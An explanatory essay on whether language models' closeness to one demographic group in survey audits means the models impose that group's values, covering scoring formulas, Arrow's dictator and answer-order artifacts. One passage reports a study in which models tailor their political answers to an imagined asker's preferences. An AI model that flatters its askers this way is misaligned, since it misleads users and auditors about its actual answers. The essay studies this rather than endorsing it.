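# Does a language model's consistent closeness to one demographic group show that it imposes that group's values?

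## What it would mean for a model to impose one group's values

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text before it. ChatGPT and other AI assistants run on such models. People now ask these assistants about politics, religion and family life, and researchers have begun to study the models with survey audits, in which they put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of human respondents. The model's answers are often closest to those of one group, such as liberals, moderates or graduates.

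Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, one of the first large audits. They gave each of 60 American demographic groups a closeness score, a number from 0 to 1 for how close a model's answers are to the group's. For OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the score was 0.721 for liberals, 0.705 for moderates and 0.661 for the very conservative. Liberals were the closest group, meaning the one with the highest score among those compared. The closest group varied by topic, and on religion the model was closer to conservatives. Averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion, the group that was closest overall was also closest on 57.5% of individual topics.

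All nine models are now obsolete, but new studies still find that one group, such as liberals, moderates or graduates, is closest to a model on most topics. These closeness scores are direct evidence only of how alike the model and the group are. People keep taking them to show that the model imposes the group's values on everyone who uses it. That may be true of some models, but it is also a claim about causes and power.

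### Base models, post-training and default answers

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, they train the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers so that the word that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given. It continues a survey question roughly as the people who wrote its training text might have.

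Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, on ratings of its own answers by people or other AI systems, and on written rules. Training on ratings makes the kinds of answers that raters prefer more probable. Human opinion can therefore enter through the people who wrote the internet text, the writers of the examples, the raters, and the staff who draft the rules. Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not think models have opinions of their own, and that they use "LM opinions" as shorthand for the opinions of the humans involved in the design.

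Post-training can change which group a model is closest to. Davinci, an OpenAI base model, was closest to moderates among the ideological groups and to people with incomes under $30,000 among the income groups. The post-trained model text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and to people earning $100,000 or more. But the post-trained model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models, so post-training does not always cause that shift, or any shift.

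Most audits look at a model's default answer, the one it gives when the prompt assigns it no persona or group to speak for. Santurkar and colleagues showed each model only a question with lettered options, read off the probability of each letter as the next word, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. This gave the model's opinion distribution, which they could compare with the shares of a human group that chose each option. Asking a model to answer as a Democrat or a widow would is a different task with its own risks. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares base and post-trained models at simulating opinions, warns that models may reduce broad categories of people to caricatures.

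A model's default answer is not necessarily neutral, because it may depend on who seems to be asking as well as on the question. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), researchers asked models which answer the person putting the question would prefer, without giving any information about that person. On average, the models picked the answer associated with Democrats 75% of the time (between 60% and 93%, depending on the model) and the one associated with Republicans 11% of the time. The researchers suspect that a good part of what audits record as a model's political position is accommodation to an imagined asker. They caution that a model's answer about its asker shows how it responds to that question, and may not match the computation that produces its other answers.

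### Resemblance, causation and imposition

A model resembles a group when its answers are similar to the group's, regardless of how either set of answers came about. A closeness score measures this resemblance, though it may do so poorly.

The causal claim is that a model answers as it does because of the group's values or a developer's choice. If it is true, the model would have answered differently had those values or that choice been different. Resemblance between a model's answers and a group's can raise this suspicion but isn't enough to confirm it. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's post-trained models matched the crowdworkers OpenAI had described in its paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant model. Those workers were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues did not conclude that the crowdworkers' opinions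 had passed into the models, because OpenAI had not disclosed which data or crowdworkers it used for its production systems. Disclosure alone would not have established the cause, because educated people may also have written a large share of the training text, in which case the models might have answered like educated people regardless of who rated their responses.

Tracking how a particular piece of training changes a model's answers is a better way to study causation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) takes this approach. It picks two groups each for party, education and religion, uses the most common answer in each group as that group's reference opinion, and separates the questions that the training covered from those that it did not. A shift on the questions outside the training would suggest that the training had changed something broader than the individual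 answers it rewarded.

Value imposition is a stronger claim still. It means making one group's or developer's values govern a model's answers to people who hold other values and did not choose these. Suppose a Catholic diocese commissions an assistant for its parishes and has it trained on the catechism. An audit would find the assistant very close to practising Catholics because of that training. But parishioners who open it to hear Catholic teaching have chosen those values, so the assistant does not impose them. If a state school system made the same assistant compulsory for all its pupils, the audit scores would be identical, but the charge of imposition would be serious.

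A model can also impose values that don't resemble any group's. A developer might instruct its model to argue against every proposal to regulate the developer's own industry, a position that no demographic group in a national survey holds. Some group would still come out closest in the audit, because one of the scores has to be the highest, but the imposed values would not be that group's.

Whether a model's default values govern its answers depends partly on how it responds when someone asks for something else. Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, using three different wordings and keeping whichever worked best. Most models moved modestly from their defaults towards the assigned group, but the gaps between groups remained. I would not put much weight on this result either way, because the test covered only role-play, and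 a person who asks for help with a letter about school policy is not asking the model to play a Republican.

A developer imposes values deliberately when it trains a model to follow values that it, or a government instructing it, has chosen. Values can also be imposed by accident, without anyone choosing them, if a company hires the raters it can find, those raters share certain views, and the model learns those views from their ratings. The distinction may make no difference to users, but it matters for blame and for the remedy, since a company can withdraw a rule more easily than it can find out which of a million ratings tilted its model.

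### Arrow's dictator

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one collective decision, has an exact definition of a person whose will always prevails. It comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Arrow starts with a set of alternatives and a number of people, each of whom ranks the alternatives from better to worse. A profile is a list with one ranking per person. A social welfare function is a rule that takes any admissible profile and returns a ranking for society.

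Person *i* is a dictator under such a rule if, for all alternatives *x* and *y*, society strictly prefers *x* to *y* whenever *i* does, "regardless of the orderings of all individuals other than *i*". The others can decide between two alternatives only when the dictator is indifferent between them.

The word "regardless" makes the definition cover every profile that could arise. Three alternatives allow 13 different rankings, if ties count, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. A survey of what people actually think supplies one of them. That profile can refute the charge of dictatorship if society goes against the supposed dictator's strict preference in even one case, but it cannot establish the charge, however much the two agree.

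The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes the economist Aanund Hylland, who wrote that a "dictator" need not be a sign of anything wrong when a theorist considers only one profile of preferences, because the group may have decided by fair votes and one member may have happened to win every time.

Looking at more profiles helps to tell a ruler from a follower only if they include some in which the candidate disagrees with everyone else. The same encyclopedia entry describes Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. Zelig joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. Whenever he prefers *x* to *y*, so does his neighbour, and *x* wins by at least two votes out of three. This holds in every profile that can arise on that committee, so Zelig meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, although he has the least power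 of the three members.

Arrow also called a rule for collective choice "imposed" if, for some pair of alternatives *x* and *y*, society can never prefer *y* to *x*, even when every person does. This restriction is fixed in advance, not dictated by any member of society. A developer's flat rule that a model must never endorse some position has this form, whereas a model that followed one group's opinions however they changed would be closer to a dictatorship. Value imposition, as defined above, covers both.

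These ideas concern individuals, so applying them to demographic groups is an extension. Social choice theorists call a group a decisive coalition if it gets *x* over *y* whenever all its members prefer *x*, whatever everybody else wants. But liberals, Catholics and graduates each disagree among themselves, so one must first define the group's preference, for instance as its most common answer. A language model is also not literally a social welfare function, because it isn't given a profile of its users' rankings. The nearest equivalent to changing the profile would be to change the texts, ratings or rules used in training, train the model again, and see whose changes the answers follow. Imposition also need not be as complete as Arrow's dictatorship. If a group's values determined most answers on abortion, that could be an imposition even if other values determined every answer about taxes.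 But judging whether a model imposes a group's values still requires knowing how its answers would have changed if opinions had been different.

### A majority that always agrees with one group

A small example shows that a program's answers can match one group's much more closely than the others' even when no group has more power over the program. Three groups of equal size, L, M and R, answer ten yes/no questions, and everyone within a group gives the same answers. L and R disagree on every question. M agrees with L on five questions and with R on the other five. The program gives the answer that at least two of the three groups give.

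| Questions | L | M | R | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6–10 | Yes | No | No | No |

The program agrees with M ten times out of ten and with L and R five times each. An auditor would report that M is the closest group by a wide margin overall, and the closest on every topic that involves opinion.

Yet the rule gives M no extra weight, because it counts each group once, regardless of which group it is. Three groups can answer a yes/no question in eight ways. L, M and R are each in the majority in six of these, and each could reverse the outcome by switching sides in four.

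A switch by M would have reversed the result on all ten questions, while a switch by L or by R would have done so on only five each. That is a fair reason to suspect that M rules, but M was in that position every time only because L and R always disagreed. If L and R both answered yes to an eleventh question and M answered no, the program would answer yes. M does meet Arrow's definition of a dictator if we count only questions on which L and R disagree, but it meets it trivially, as Zelig does.

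Other rules would have produced the same ten answers:

| Rule behind the answers | Agreement with L, M and R | Answer if L and R want yes and M wants no |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of the three groups decides | 5, 10, 5 | Yes |
| M decides | 5, 10, 5 | No |
| A developer wrote a fixed answer sheet that happens to match M | 5, 10, 5 | Whatever is on the sheet |

The middle column is all that an audit of the ten questions can deliver, and it is identical in every row.

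Voting theorists distinguish success, which is getting the outcome one wants, from decisiveness, which is getting that outcome and having been crucial to it. A closeness score resembles a measure of success. *Success versus decisiveness*, a 2004 working paper, argues that success matters in its own right when judging a voting rule. On that view, L and R might still have a grievance about getting their way only half the time. M's lack of extra power does not settle whether closeness to one group wrongs the others.

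Scores from real models are far less stark than 10 against 5. Davinci, the base model, scored 0.792 with moderates, 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives. The shape is that of the example, with the middle group ahead and the two sides level, but the lead is under two hundredths. A model that had absorbed something like the majority view from a mixed body of text could produce such figures, and so could a number of other processes. The main candidates, several of which may be at work in the same model, are these:

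- the scoring formula, which may favour groups whose answers are spread in a particular way;
- the choice of questions and groups, since a different survey or a different way of dividing people can yield a different winner;
- hedging, where a model picks a middle or "it depends" option and so lands near people who hold moderate views;
- the training data, if some groups wrote more of the text than others;
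- the raters, whose preferences post-training may pass on without anyone intending it;
- a deliberate choice of values by a developer or a government.

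## How the closest group is calculated

To find which group a model is closest to, an auditor has to put the model's answers and those of thousands of people on one scale. The auditor usually chooses the questions, works out each group's opinion distribution, puts the questions to the model, extracts its answers, scores how closely they match each group's, and ranks the groups by their average score. Most of this method comes from Santurkar and colleagues, and later audits tend to change only one or two steps.

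### Getting comparable answers

Santurkar and colleagues took their 1,498 questions from 15 existing Pew polls and called the collection OpinionQA. Pew's experts had picked the topics and worded the questions. Thousands of respondents had answered each poll and stated their age, income, religion and party. For every question, the researchers worked out what share of each group had chosen each option. Pew supplies weights that correct for gaps in its sample, so a respondent from a part of the population that rarely answers polls counts as more than one person.

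The model gets the same question with the options in the pollster's order, for instance from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Because the wording of a prompt can affect a model's answer, Santurkar and colleagues repeated the analysis with other prompt formats and with the options shuffled, and found similar results.

The model's answer is the set of probabilities it gives the option letters, rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.04 and D 0.01, and spreads the other 0.50 over words that aren't option letters. Dividing each letter's probability by the four letters' total, 0.50, gives an opinion distribution of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. This distribution takes only one pass through the model to compute, but it may not match what the model would write in its own words.

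Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used written replies instead. They asked ten commercial models each question 20 times, converted every reply to a number on the survey's scale, and kept each model's most common number for each question. Their conversion rules agreed with hand labelling for 97.6% of 127 replies that were more than a bare number. Keeping only the most common answer leaves out some variation between replies. On average, about five of DeepSeek V4's 20 replies to a question differed from its most common one, compared with about one in 20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

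### The score for one question

The OpinionQA score compares the model's distribution with the group's, question by question:

closeness score = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options, leaving out any option to refuse. W is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the group's answers and the model's. If the options are numbered 1 to N, W is the smallest average number of steps per person needed to move the group's members between options until their answers are spread exactly like the model's. Moving the whole group by one step gives an average of 1, and moving a tenth of it by two steps gives 0.2. W can't exceed N − 1, the average when everybody moves from one end of the scale to the other, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

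Take a question with four options, and a model that puts all its probability on the second:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance (W) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | | |
| Group A | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| Group B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.733 |

For group A to match the model, 10% of its members have to move one step up from option 1, 20% one step down from option 3, and 10% two steps down from option 4. The distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the score is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.833. In group B, 40% have to move one step up from option 1 and the other two terms are the same, so the distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the score is 0.733. Group A is therefore closer on this question. An auditor repeats the calculation for every question and every group, and the group with the highest average score is the closest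 group.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close to putting all its probability on one option, typically giving more than 99% to a single answer.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because survey options usually have an order. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that answers "A fair amount" should count as closer to them than one that answers "Not at all". With four options, the first model scores 0.667 and the second scores 0. Many common measures of the difference between distributions ignore the order, so both models would get the same score. If the last option doesn't fit the order, such as "Neither", the researchers place it at the average position of the others, which affects the scores of models that hedge.

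Two quite different sets of answers can still get a high score, so the scores are not rates of agreement. Group B scored 0.733, although only 30% of its members chose the model's answer. To help interpret the scores, Santurkar and colleagues also scored human groups against each other. They found that most of the nine models were about as close to the overall US public as Democrats and Republicans are to each other on climate change. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the general public than any of the models were.

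### Which Americans the early models were closest to

The four base models in OpinionQA were closest to people on lower incomes, to moderates, and to Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar snapshots of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers. They describe OpenAI's post-trained models as closer to people who are liberal, well-off, well-educated and either not religious or of a religion other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. Their scores for ideology and income show that this summary fits some of those models better than others:

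| Model | Training | Closest ideological group | Closest income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI) | Base | Moderate | Under $30,000 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | Base | Moderate | Under $30,000 |
| j1-grande (AI21 Labs) | Base | Moderate | Under $30,000 |
| j1-jumbo (AI21 Labs) | Base | Moderate | Under $30,000 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21 Labs) | Post-trained | Moderate | Under $30,000 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | Post-trained | Conservative | Under $30,000 |
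| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | Post-trained | Moderate | Under $30,000 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Post-trained | Liberal | $100,000 or more |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Post-trained | Liberal | $100,000 or more |

Of the nine models in this audit, only the two newest from OpenAI were closest to liberals and to the highest earners, the profile people often associate with the audit. Some models' closest group led by a very small margin. For text-ada-001, conservatives scored 0.707 and moderates 0.706.

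The audit also found groups that scored low with all nine models, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, and people who often attend religious services. Listing only the closest group for each model would not show this pattern, which can occur even when the closest group differs between models.

### Comparing countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's answers with those of people in different countries, rather than American groups. The researchers gave one assistant from the AI company Anthropic a set of 2,556 questions called GlobalOpinionQA, drawn from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and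 South American countries. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, the answers still resembled American, Canadian and some European opinion more than Russian opinion.

Durmus and colleagues scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap and ignores the order of the options. The model in the earlier example puts all its probability on option 2 of 4. If 60% of people in each of two countries choose option 2, and the other 40% choose option 1 in the first country and option 4 in the second, both countries would get the same Jensen-Shannon score. The OpinionQA formula would give the first country 0.867 and the second 0.733. A score of 0.7 in one audit is therefore not comparable with a 0.7 in the other.

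### Which Europeans current models are closest to

In a more recent study, Wightman and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the European company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They compared the models with all 50,116 respondents to the latest wave of the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked the models, in English only, 47 of the survey's questions about values and opinions, on topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and the importance of tradition. They left out eight of these because at least one model had declined to answer all 20 times it was asked.

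This audit gives every respondent a closeness score of their own. For one question, the score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R

and a person's overall score is the average over the questions. A group's score is the average over its members. The text of the paper defines R as the number of answer options, whereas an algorithm in its appendix refers to the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5 these are 5 and 4, so two people at opposite ends would score 0.2 by one reading and 0 by the other. That changes the level of the scores a good deal but should do little to the order of the groups. It would only alter slightly how much each question counts, because the survey mixes scales of five, six and eleven points.

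The formula is closely related to OpinionQA's, though it looks different. When a model gives one answer to a question, turning a group's distribution into the model's means moving every member from their own answer to that one. The Wasserstein distance is then the average distance between the members' answers and the model's. In group A above, 60% of people give the model's answer, 30% are one step away and 10% are two steps away, which averages to 0.5 as before. With N − 1 as the divisor, both methods give group A a score of 0.833.

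The methods give different results when a model's probability is spread over several options. If a model's distribution matched group A's exactly, OpinionQA's formula would give it a score of 1. Reducing the same model to its most common answer, option 2, would bring the score back to 0.833. When a model is reduced to one answer per question, it can score 1 only with a group whose members all give that answer.

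The models' average scores across all respondents ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. To compare groups, Wightman and colleagues measured how far each group's score was above or below each model's average, then averaged these differences over the ten models. They recomputed the results many times with resampled respondents and model replies. The overall scores varied considerably, but the differences between groups stayed much the same, which is a good reason to trust the ranking of groups more than the scores themselves.

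Scores rose with education and income, and were higher for people in white-collar occupations and those who had grown up without financial difficulties. People who said they were living comfortably scored almost 0.04 above those who were struggling the most. Non-religious respondents were closer to the models than religious ones, and among religious denominations Protestants were the closest and Muslims the furthest. Women were slightly closer than men. Scores were highest in Scandinavia and central Europe and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Sweden scored highest and Bulgaria lowest, about 0.09 apart.

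Some results don't fit the profile of a prosperous city-dweller who is always online. People on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than people in big cities. Respondents who spent the least time on the internet were among the closest, as were those who spent the most. Wightman and colleagues suggest that heavy internet users may have written more of the training text, but that can't explain why people who are rarely online were also close. The 15 traits they compared did not include political ideology, so the audit doesn't show whether liberals would still be closest.

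Sweden might be closer to the models than Bulgaria just because more of its people have degrees and comfortable incomes. To test this, the researchers reweighted each country's respondents until all the countries had roughly the same mix of traits. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the spread of the country averages (their standard deviation) fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Something about living in Sweden or Bulgaria, apart from the traits the survey recorded, is associated with how close people are to the models.

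Wightman and colleagues also used the individual scores to test how well a person's country and traits predict their closeness to a language model. They fitted statistical models to nine tenths of the respondents at a time and tested the predictions on the rest. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in closeness for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. All 15 traits together explained about as much as country, or less. Country and traits combined explained from 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7).

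This leaves more than half of the variance unexplained for every model. Two Swedish Protestants with the same education and income can differ widely in how close they are to the same assistant, and many Bulgarians will be closer to it than many Swedes. A group is closest because of its average, which is a poor guide to whether a particular member will find the model agreeable.

The predictions also depended on the questions. For 21 of them, respondents heard a short description of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and said how much that person was like them. On these questions, country explained much less of the variance for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, though it remained a strong predictor for Claude Opus 4.6.

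Wightman and colleagues worry that assistants may reinforce the values of people who are already privileged, but they did not study how the models affect their users.

### The same score for judgements about texts

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, applied OpinionQA's score to ratings of texts instead of survey answers. Companies and researchers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators to produce such ratings, for example to flag offensive comments. The study took 7,210 texts that 971 people had already rated on five-point scales for how polite an email was, how intimate a tweet was or how offensive a Reddit comment was. It gave the same task to 23 models that anyone can download and run. Eleven were base models and 12 were post-trained, and all but one of the post-trained models had a base version in the set.

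When the prompt contained no demographic profile, the models' ratings were closest overall to those of White and college-educated annotators. The ratings were about equally close to men's and women's. Most base models were closest to the oldest annotators, while most post-trained models were closest to the youngest.

Which education group the models are closest to depends on the task. All 12 post-trained models were closest to college-educated annotators when rating politeness, but nine of the 12 were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less when rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments.

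The number of annotators also affects the score, because a few ratings give a poor estimate of a group's distribution. Suppose that a model's distribution matches group A's exactly, at 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%. Against a large sample from group A, it would score close to 1. Against a single annotator from the group, whose distribution is 100% on the option they picked, it would score 0.74 on average. A model that always gives option 2 would average 0.833 in both cases. Groups with few annotators are therefore at a disadvantage with models that spread their probability widely, as base models do. Many Black and Asian groups in these data had only one annotator per text.

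Occhipinti and colleagues dealt with this by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and recalculating the scores. The gaps for the base models shrank substantially, and a few reversed, so most of these models' apparent preference for White annotators came from differences in the number of annotators per group. The gaps for the post-trained models also shrank, but every one of these models was still closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The racial ordering for post-trained models is therefore fairly solid, at least on these three English-language tasks, but the size of the gaps is uncertain.

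Other studies of annotation differ on how general the pattern is. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) also reports ratings closer to White than to Black annotators. But *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that the favoured group changed from dataset to dataset and was sometimes a minority. The probability that a model agreed with any given group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, and the choice of model, the prompt and the difficulty of the text all helped predict agreement. That study counted whether a model and a person gave the same label, so it could have missed differences between whole distributions. Even so, its small effects are a reason not to assume that a model closest to White annotators on one collection of texts will also be closest to them on another.

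Occhipinti and colleagues also tested whether naming a group in the prompt brings a model's ratings closer to that group's. With base models, it brought them closer on average for every group. With the post-trained models, a profile describing a Black annotator made the ratings less like those of Black annotators, especially on offensiveness. Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. A profile describing a woman raised them by 0.039, although the women in the data rated the comments almost exactly as the average annotator did.

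## How scoring alone can produce a closest group

A model can have a closest group even if it never prefers one answer to another. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 25%, whatever the question is about. The options run from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and three groups have answered. OpinionQA's formula gives these scores:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance (W) | Score |
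|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | | |
| Group C | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| Group D | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| Group E | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 1.05 | 0.650 |

C and D lean in opposite directions and get the same score. E leans the same way as D but scores much lower because its members agree with one another more. To spread D's answers evenly across the four options, 15% of the group must move three steps, from option 1 to option 4, and 5% must move one step, from option 2 to option 3, which averages 0.5 steps per person. In E, 45% of the group must leave option 1, mostly for options 3 and 4, and the average is 1.05 steps.

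Over hundreds of questions, the group closest to this model would tend to be the one with the most evenly divided answers. Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread, here on a scale from 0 (everybody gives the same answer) to 1 (all options are equally common). C and D each have an entropy of 0.92, and E has an entropy of 0.63. The ranking would be a scoring artifact, because it would depend only on how much each group's members disagree with one another.

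### Census questions and the letter A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) argues that something like this happened in the early audits. The researchers put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models, from small base models such as GPT-2 up to GPT-4. The questions cover facts about a person, such as sex, age, health insurance and income, not opinions. The researchers could compare the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million Americans.

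The base models' answers depended little on the question. Americans split almost evenly on the survey question about their sex, while most answer no to the one about whether they gave birth in the past year. Yet a model typically spread its probability across the possible answers about as evenly on one question as on the other. Larger models spread theirs more evenly than smaller ones on every question.

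Much of the difference between models came from bias towards particular answer letters. The researchers put the answers in every possible order while keeping the letters in place, and measured how much more often each model picked "A" than it would by chance. All the models had a substantial bias towards A, and post-training did not noticeably weaken it. Models with a few billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) or fewer often put almost all their probability on one letter.

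In a further experiment on some of the base models, the researchers shuffled letters and positions separately. An option's letter generally affected the models' answers more than whether it came first in the list. When the researchers labelled an option "I" instead of "B", the small models favoured I. The researchers attribute this to "A" and "I" both being common first words in English sentences. With letters such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions grew.

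People are also sensitive to order, and tend to favour options near the top of a written list. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine models react as people do to reversed answer order, reworded questions and the removal of middle options. They also added typos, which don't affect people's answers. No model reproduced all the human patterns, and typos shifted every model's answers. An auditor therefore can't assume that order effects in the model and in the human respondents will cancel out.

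Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to remove the bias by averaging each model's answers over the different orders of the answer choices. The base models' averages were almost perfectly even on every question. The post-trained models' averages varied more from question to question but were generally still more even than Americans' answers. Every model was closer to an even spread than to the population of the US or any state. GPT-4 came nearest to the census data, but it was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

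The researchers repeated the analysis with OpinionQA's surveys and 60 demographic groups, and with the international surveys that Durmus and colleagues had used. Again, the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the closer the models appeared to be to it. In OpinionQA, the groups with the most evenly spread answers are moderates for ideology, people on low incomes for income, and Protestants and Catholics for religion. Santurkar and colleagues had found these groups closest to all the base models. The groups with the least evenly spread answers for age and marital status are people aged 65 and over and widowed people, who scored low with every model.

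Santurkar and colleagues pointed to similar pools of writers as an explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a simpler one, that the scores reflect the groups more than the models.

### What an even average means

Averaging a model's responses over every order of the answer options can make it look balanced even when its choices don't depend on the question. For example, a model might always pick A. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and each option is labeled A in six of them, so the model's average is exactly 25% for every option. The same is true of any model that responds only to letters or positions.

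An even average therefore means that the options' content had no effect on the model's answers, not that the model judged the options equally good. If moderates are closest to such a model, we can't infer from this whether the model is moderate.

I think this makes the entropy explanation convincing for the base models, though it is less complete than it looks. Suppose a model's average is 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, which is nearly even with a slight lean towards support. Group D would then score 0.883 and group C 0.783, although both are equally divided. A slight lean that recurs across many questions could affect the ranking as much as large differences in entropy. The correlation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found doesn't rule this out, because moderates tend both to be evenly divided and to hold views between those of the other groups, and either property could make them the closest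 group.

Averaging over option orders also changes what the model is asked. Pew doesn't randomise the options on scales such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", because their order conveys information. Only two of the 24 possible orders of a four-point scale run from one end to the other, so in the other 22 the model gets a jumbled scale that no respondent saw. If a large model responds to the content when the scale is intact but chooses by letter when it is jumbled, averaging will make a real preference look weaker than it is.

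Santurkar and colleagues had run a weaker version of this test themselves, with one random order per question instead of an average over many. For three of their nine models the closest ideological group changed, and the new closest group led by less than 0.01 each time. AI21 Labs' post-trained model, for example, went from moderates to the very conservative. But the two OpenAI models that had been closest to liberals stayed closest to them. The liberals' lead over moderates and conservatives grew, although their small lead over the very liberal shrank:

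| Model | Order of options | Liberal | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Pew's order | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.748 |
| text-davinci-002 | Shuffled | 0.727 | 0.713 | 0.686 |
| text-davinci-003 | Pew's order | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.683 |
| text-davinci-003 | Shuffled | 0.708 | 0.687 | 0.661 |

A bias towards particular answer letters is unlikely to produce this result. When the options are in random order, a preference for A favours the liberal answer on some questions and the conservative one on others, and these effects should roughly cancel out over 1,498 questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift of post-trained models towards liberals, the educated and the wealthy could be an artifact of the order and labels of the options. However, they left OpenAI's models out of their work with OpinionQA's surveys because of the cost, so they did not test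 this on the two models that had shown the shift most clearly. Entropy explains the base models' closeness to moderates well, but I don't think it explains text-davinci-003's closeness to liberals.

Three of the post-trained models they did test also broke the pattern. Entropy did not predict which groups were closest to Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat or its two Llama 3 Instruct models when the options were in Pew's order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still conclude from the averaged answers that entropy explains closeness for all the models they studied. That is right if the exceptions came from letter bias, which averaging removes, but wrong if these models were responding to the questions and the jumbled scales hid it. The exceptions matter because these three models had used the most computing power in their initial training, and today's models have used far more.

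### Models that repeat themselves

No published study seems to have repeated the 43-model test on models from 2025 or 2026. Many recent models don't spread their answers evenly when they reply in words. In the European audit by Wightman and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

Giving the same answer across repeated runs rules out a model that picks at random each time, but it doesn't show that the content of the question determines the answer. A model that always picks option A would also give the same answer every time. An auditor can detect this only by reordering the options and checking whether the model keeps choosing the same answer or the same position.

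Other recent work also finds too little variety in models' answers, but most of it prompts the model to play a role and so doesn't measure default answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares how often two people from a group give the same answer with how often two answers from a model match. Before any training on survey data, three of the four models gave matching answers too often on all three opinion surveys. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that, in a survey about purchases, models behaved almost as if everyone facing the same offer would respond identically. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which used a survey of security professionals, models' answers barely changed between runs but matched the experts' answers poorly.

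Some of the narrowing arises because any method that predicts a person's answer from limited information will favour typical answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that the variance of language models' answers was 67% to 85% of the human variance, compared with 72% for a conventional statistical model doing the same task. The language models' variance was close to the human level on partisan questions but far too low on questions of personal judgement.

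Models whose answers vary too little should match divided groups badly, the reverse of what happens when answers are spread evenly. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. When told to answer as members of various groups, the model failed most often on the questions where people were most divided.

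### Near-certain answers

Santurkar and colleagues had already seen the same problem in text-davinci-003. The model assigned over 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, a level of approval not found in any large group of Americans. They tested whether the model was reproducing some groups' most common opinions and omitting the rest. They adjusted each ideological group's answers so that almost all of them fell on the group's most common option, then compared the model with both the adjusted and the real answers. On contentious topics, its answers converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates.

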